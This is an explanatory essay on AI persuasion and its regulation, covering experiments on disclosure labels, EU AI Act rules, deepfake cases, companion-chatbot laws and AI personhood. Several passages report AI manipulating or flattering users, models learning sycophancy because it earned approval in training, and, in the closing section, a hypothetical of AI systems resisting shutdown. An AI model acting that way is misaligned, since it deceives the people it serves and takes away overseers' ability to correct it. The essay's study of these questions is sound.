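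Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within 10 years and how large their impact would be.

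The table shows the effects of the existential headlines, in points on the scale given.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | –0.42* | +0.11* |

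*Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The correction matters because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so some results would probably look significant by chance. The frightening headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. The best evidence for distraction is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. It just missed significance and didn't recur in the larger Study 3, where people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

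*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the result to show that the distraction claim isn't true. That goes too far, because five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas policymakers with limited time have to choose between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

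Funding could also shift even if public opinion doesn't. Some evidence suggests that funding for work on present harms has not collapsed. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a few months after the best-known extinction warnings. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's more immediate effects. But interest in AI was growing generally, so groups working on present harms might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

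People who worry about extinction may need to talk about nearer harms to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Two camps and a historian

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some researchers who studied AI's existing harms criticised the letter for concentrating on speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues use the dispute to examine the supposed split between "AI ethics" and "alignment".

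They find real differences. People in the alignment camp generally think uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible, while those in the ethics camp consider it extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. The alignment camp also tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, whereas the ethics camp gives priority to people who are already badly off. But both camps distrust technology companies to regulate themselves, worry about competitive pressure and want stronger rules. Many people also don't fit either description. (Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, so parts of their account are hard to check.)

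Yuval Noah Harari worries mainly about what AI will do to institutions, yet he has signed at least two public calls that many people associate with the alignment camp. A press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP lists him among the main signatories of the 2023 letter. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists him as a signatory of a second statement, from October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised both, says the second statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures.

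The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. Technical research could meet the first condition and a vote the second, but neither could meet both. Harari said superintelligence would probably break the "operating system of human civilization", the phrase he had used about language in 2023. He wanted companies to build controllable AI instead, so he seems to regard control as one way of protecting institutions.

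Open letters don't make companies comply, though. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the 2023 letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

### "Morally binding"

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

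Suppose an auditor finds that a company's new chatbot deceives users about elections, and the company releases it anyway. The accord gives no court the power to stop the release or impose a fine. It could still help if auditors publish their findings, because customers and journalists could react. But a company under pressure from a competitor can ignore bad publicity more easily than a court order. A legislature therefore has to make the results binding, even when technical safety can supply the audit.

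Even a binding rule needs careful drafting and enforcement. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the EU requirement to report serious incidents has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it broadly enough to cover events like the attack on Hugging Face. Otherwise, the public may depend on the victim to reveal what happened.

The industry also spends money to influence who writes the rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees opposed to strict AI regulation, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

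Not all of this money opposes regulation. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. But even spending in favour of safety lets a company influence the rules it will have to follow. $100 million can't buy Congress, since parties and their allies spent several times as much on Senate advertising in two weeks that autumn. It could matter much more in a single primary, or to a legislator who is deciding whether an AI bill is worth the trouble. Leading the Future's decision to target Bores is better evidence of what its donors wanted than of what their money achieved.

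### Twenty-eight thousand volunteers

Institutions need technical work just as much. A legislature might, for example, forbid popular chatbots from shifting users' support for a political party by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, unless the user has asked for a one-sided argument. To enforce this, a regulator could run an ordinary persuasion experiment, in which one group of volunteers asks the chatbot about the parties and a control group discusses something unrelated.

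If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the regulator would need about 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift. At £2 each, 28,000 volunteers would cost £56,000, which a national agency could easily afford. But the agency would have to repeat the test for new models and other subjects, using the version the public gets. It would also need staff who could tell whether the company had trained the model to pass.

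Without that expertise, the regulator would depend on the company's own results. Companies, and perhaps eventually AI systems, could also try to sway the people who supervise AI. So the regulator should publish its methods and let outside researchers repeat the tests, rather than rely on a few officials' impressions of a system.

The test still couldn't show whether 1 point is the right limit. A shift of that size might come from a slanted summary or from a fact about a candidate that many voters hadn't known, and a regulator that treated both alike would penalize accurate information. Engineers could help separate the two by checking the claims in each conversation. Legislators and courts would still have to decide how much influence is acceptable, and voters need to be able to remove legislators who decide badly.

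## Which laws and proposed rules address AI manipulation?

Most rules that address AI manipulation require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but experiments suggest that this barely makes the AI less persuasive. The European Union also bans some manipulation. A chatbot that misled voters would probably not fall under the ban, though, because an authority would have to show that it was likely to cause significant harm. Other rules cover companion chatbots, the testing of powerful models and whether an AI system can be a legal person. US courts have struck down some of the strictest election laws for restricting free speech.

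### Harari's first rule

In his 2023 essay, Harari wrote that the first regulation he would suggest was to make AI disclose that it is AI. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, now requires roughly this. According to the European Commission's summary, the article has applied since 2 August 2026 and binds both providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them. Chatbot providers must design their chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to what the chatbots generate. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

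The EU postponed many of the Act's other duties in 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *You Talkin' to Me?*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes Article 50 as largely untouched. The main exception was a short delay for older systems, which had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

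The rule on text has a large gap. A campaign worker who has AI write an article about immigration can publish it without a label if he checks it and takes editorial responsibility. This exemption makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to tidy up its prose, but it means readers can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article. A covert operator who already hides his identity is unlikely to label anything, though the law lets an authority fine him if it finds him.

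California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using a bot to sell Californians something or influence their vote while deliberately misleading them about whether it is human. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. Intent to deceive is hard to prove, and the law doesn't require platforms to look for bots. Utah and Maine have since passed disclosure laws that deal mainly with business. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considers too burdensome, although an executive order can't repeal them.

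Disclosure rules restrict speech less than a ban does, but they can still threaten anonymous speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court protected the right to hand out unsigned political leaflets. If a government could make anyone it suspected of being a bot prove they were human, it could use that power to identify anonymous critics.

### Does the label change anyone's mind?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was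 0.11 points, effectively zero, even though nearly 95% of participants who saw either label believed it.

The researchers chose policies that few people have firm opinions about, so that the messages would have some effect and a label could reduce it. Older participants did respond about 3 points less to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human. The study may also have been too small to detect a very small average effect of the labels.

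Some earlier research seemed more favourable to labels, but it measured people's opinion of arguments, which is a poor guide to the arguments' effect on them. In an experiment by Teigen and colleagues, described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the evidence, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, in a nationally representative sample, that labels made people think the content was less accurate but didn't change their support for the policy in question, a universal basic income.

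A label might matter more in a live conversation, where people might otherwise think they were talking to a person. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. Only the disclosure about the chatbot varied, not the chatbot itself.

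| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying that the chatbot was AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

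The longer disclosure told people that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this goal. It roughly halved the effect, and people reported arguing back more in their heads. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered. The benefit might also wear off as people get used to the disclosure, and a dishonest campaign could simply state a false goal. They therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

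A disclosure of this kind has a drawback, because it reduced the chatbot's influence even though the chatbot's claims were no less accurate for the people who saw it. A health agency honestly trying to persuade people to get vaccinated would presumably lose some influence too. Participants who saw the longer disclosure also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

A separate EU regulation already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for chatbots. Meta and Google responded to that regulation by ending political advertising in the EU in 2025. If AI companies did the same, voters would see fewer campaign chatbots, but small parties would lose a cheap way to reach voters.

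Warnings about flattery have similar limits. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Telling them it was AI had no detectable effect. Telling them it might agree even when they were wrong made them trust it a little less, but did not make them more willing to apologise or make amends. People who have read such a warning may therefore feel better protected than they are.

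These experiments are weak evidence against using disclosure to counter fake people. If one man runs 50 accounts that support a bypass, villagers could tell from labels on all 50 that they hadn't heard from 50 residents, whether or not the arguments were good. Labels would also keep someone from spending an evening trying to change a bot's mind, one of Harari's concerns. Disclosure therefore seems worth requiring, but lawmakers shouldn't count on it to reduce persuasion.

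### Election deepfakes in court

More than half of US states had passed laws on election deepfakes by 2025. Most require a label or forbid deceptive fakes in the weeks before an election. The laws generally apply to people who make or share the material, and a few also apply to platforms.

California passed two strict laws on election deepfakes in 2024. One let candidates and others sue people who knowingly or recklessly spread deceptive fakes about an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice, challenged the laws. He could have kept the parody up with a label, but the required text was so large that it would have filled his screen.

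A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both laws. He found that the law on spreading fakes violated the First Amendment, and that the law on platforms conflicted with a federal statute that shields them from liability for what users post. Mendez thought people could answer a misleading video with more speech. That works better against an obvious parody released months before the vote than against a realistic fake released the night before.

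Other states' laws differ, so the rulings don't settle all of them. In a case about Minnesota's law, the state relied on a statement from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation. The judge excluded the statement in January 2025 because it cited articles that AI had invented.

A rule about the method of communication may be easier to defend than one about deceptive content. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled fairly quickly that an existing law restricting automated calls with artificial voices also covers AI voices. It did not have to decide which political statements were misleading. The commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges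 in 2025.

Under a law against deceptive content, someone has to decide what is deceptive, and that person may have an interest in the answer. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods, which isn't specific to AI, lets ministers order people to publish corrections, and ministers have used it repeatedly against opposition politicians. Labels for AI-generated content can be abused too. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) warns that people may strategically report content as fake, and that a false label can get genuine content removed. Being able to challenge such mistakes is particularly important when the content embarrasses a minister, and the paper recommends giving people a real opportunity to do so.

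### Would the EU's ban catch a political chatbot?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act goes beyond disclosure and bans some manipulation. It has applied since February 2025 and binds providers and deployers, including those who use openly available models. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

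Suppose a political party in an EU country runs a chatbot that tells voters a rival plans to cut pensions. It makes 22 factual claims in a conversation, six or seven of them false, as in the most persuasive conversations in the British experiments. The party is using an AI system, so the ban could apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain what else an authority would have to show.

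The ban applies only if the chatbot uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This is easy to show if the party told the chatbot to make things up. If the party only asked for as many facts as possible, it could say the false claims were accidental. That excuse is weak, because the Commission accepts that accidental falsehoods may fall outside the ban only if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and nobody intends or uses the system for a sensitive purpose such as elections.

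The ban can also apply to unintended manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval during training, much like the models that learned to tell gullible users what they wanted to hear.

The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Six false claims about a voter's pension could well impair her decision. But when researchers told a chatbot to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, so the party could argue that its true claims would have persuaded her anyway.

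An authority wouldn't have to prove that the voter had changed her vote, because a likely effect is enough. It could test the party's argument by giving some volunteers the original chatbot and others a version without the false claims. If both versions shifted opinion equally, the party would have a fairly good defence, although its voters would still have been misinformed.

The EU AI Act bans AI manipulation only if the changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says broader harm to society may compound these. A woman whom a chatbot manipulates into voting for a different party has suffered none of these harms. If that party wins and cuts her pension, she loses money, but the loss also depends on millions of other voters and on parliament. The case would probably fail this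 test, particularly since the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. It would be much stronger if the same chatbot persuaded her to move her savings into a fraudulent fund. Breaking the ban carries the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

The guidelines don't bind courts, and a court might give more weight to the Act's stated aim of protecting democracy. There is good reason for caution about that, because if misleading voters counted as significant harm, a government that controlled its national regulator could try to ban the opposition's chatbot over a disputed pension figure. The strict condition on harm makes the ban weak against political manipulation but also harder to abuse.

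The Act's rules for high-risk systems fit the pension chatbot better. They cover AI systems intended to influence how people vote, and require providers to manage risks, keep records, achieve appropriate accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties would apply without proof that a particular voter had come to harm. But the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Until then, parties can use such chatbots in elections without these safeguards.

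### Testing a model before its release

The AI Act also requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from those models. A code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 explains how they can do this and lists four risks they must always consider: harmful manipulation; loss of control; cyberattacks; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers, and it mentions damage to democratic processes. This definition fits the pension chatbot far better than Article 5's list of harms does.

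A company that signs the code agrees to test its model for each of these risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are law, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing required OpenAI to assess a risk it had dropped from its own framework a few months earlier. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which would leave out most political manipulation.

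It is hard to tell whether the code works, because companies send their full reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them. The code also misses smaller models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times the tokens it was trained on. For the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, which became more persuasive with the help of a reward model, this gives

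6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³,

or about one-fourteenth of the threshold. A rule based on computation therefore misses a model that becomes persuasive through later changes, although Article 5 can still apply to the person who uses it.

Harari wanted something stricter, a safety check before release like the one for new drugs. The comparison partly works because a persuasion experiment resembles a drug trial. But a chatbot, unlike a pill, can change after approval, because the company can rewrite its instructions in minutes. A drug also mostly affects the person who takes it, while a chatbot that shifts each user's opinion slightly could pass a trial on individuals and still affect the outcome of a close election.

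An approval agency would also have considerable power over political speech. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and its rules require their output to uphold "core socialist values". Under an accompanying standard, models should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions, including some about overthrowing the socialist system. These rules are among the closest now in force to Harari's proposal, and the government uses them partly to protect itself from criticism. A democratic agency could lower the risk by testing only measurable effects, such as how many false claims a model makes, and by letting companies appeal to a court.

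### Companion chatbots in California and China

Lawmakers have moved faster on emotional attachment to AI, largely because of harm to teenagers. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, after the country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025.

| | California | China (as drafted in December 2025) |
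|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that offer companion chatbots to Californians | Companies that offer human-like AI services to the public in China |
| Telling users that it is AI | When a reasonable person might be misled, and always for known minors | Always |
| Reminders to take a break | For known minors, every three hours | For everyone, after two hours of continuous use |
| Suicidal users | The company must have a procedure for responding, and publish it | A person must take over the conversation if a user openly threatens suicide |
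| Manipulation | No general ban | No "emotional traps" that lead to unreasonable decisions, and no designing for dependence |
| Enforcement | People who are harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Regulators, with security assessments for large services |

The reminder that a chatbot isn't human is probably the weakest part of both sets of rules, since a similar banner made no difference in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. But that experiment involved a single short conversation with adults, and a break after three hours might help a teenager by getting him to stop. Rules about how companies design the product seem more promising because they don't depend on users resisting something they enjoy. A New York bill would take this approach by banning features it defines as unsafe for minors.

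China's rules have already changed some products. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents, with the rules about to take effect. This shows that companies are responding to the law, but it doesn't show that users are better off, since some will have lost a companion they valued.

The Chinese draft also forbade these services to produce content that endangers national security or spreads rumours that disrupt public order. Users would get some protection from emotional manipulation, but their AI companions could not speak freely about the government. The same regulator would enforce the rules on manipulation and on content, and the security assessments would give it a reason to look closely at what companions say.

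In the United States, companies have argued that restrictions on chatbots violate free speech. Character.AI made this argument after a Florida mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. Rules about break reminders or suicide procedures should be easier to defend in court than rules about which opinions a companion chatbot may express.

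### Should an AI be able to own a company?

Harari's most distinctive proposal is a law explicitly stating that no AI system can be a legal person. He told Klein that this wouldn't stop technical progress and would put AI companies in the difficult position of having to explain to the public why they opposed it. He worries that AI-run businesses could give money to politicians in return for more rights for AI. The systems might also argue for those rights themselves. OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates*, an AI-generated summary from August 2026, reports his warning that AI could use what it knows about individual users to sway them on this question.

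The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to things like rivers and animals. These laws are in force but have had little effect so far, since no American court or legislature has recognised an AI system as a person.

Bans on AI personhood may also miss the most practical route to the outcome Harari fears. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that company law may already let software control a business. Someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then leave the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. A ban on AI personhood wouldn't address it, because the legal person would be the company, not the program. A law requiring every company to have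 a human who answers for its decisions would do more to prevent it.

One state's ban also doesn't bind other countries. Harari imagines Qatar, which has plenty of money and energy but few citizens, welcoming millions of AI-run companies that trade worldwide. Other countries would then have to decide whether to let those companies open bank accounts or sue in their courts. Countries already restrict foreign companies in some ways. American law, for example, bars them from spending on American elections. So a country could trade with AI-run foreign companies and still keep them out of its politics.

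The comparison with corporations supports Harari up to a point. American companies can spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising, though they can't give money directly to candidates for federal office. If an AI-run company had the same rights, it might continue its owner's political influence after there was no owner left to question. But lawmakers can grant some legal rights without granting others. For example, a company can own property and make contracts but can't vote or marry.

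In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Supporters of a limited legal status for AI argue that a system with its own insured fund could pay a victim even if nobody could establish which programmer had made the mistake. More than 150 experts objected to the Parliament's idea in an open letter, and the EU never adopted it. The main danger is that a company would make its AI a separate legal person with very little money, so a cheated customer would win her case but collect nothing. Compulsory insurance would reduce this risk, but it would work just as well if the company remained liable, so it isn't much of a reason to make the AI a legal person.

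Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts could reduce the risk of conflict with humans. They imagine future systems that have their own goals and that people can switch off at any time. Without rights, such a system would have nothing to lose by resisting, and people who expected it to resist would have a reason to strike first. With property and contract rights, both sides would gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting. The argument depends on AI systems really having such goals, and there is little evidence of that so far. It also assumes that the systems would limit themselves to trade. They could spend their wealth on advertising and lobbying, so property rights alone could give them some of the political influence that Harari wants to prevent.
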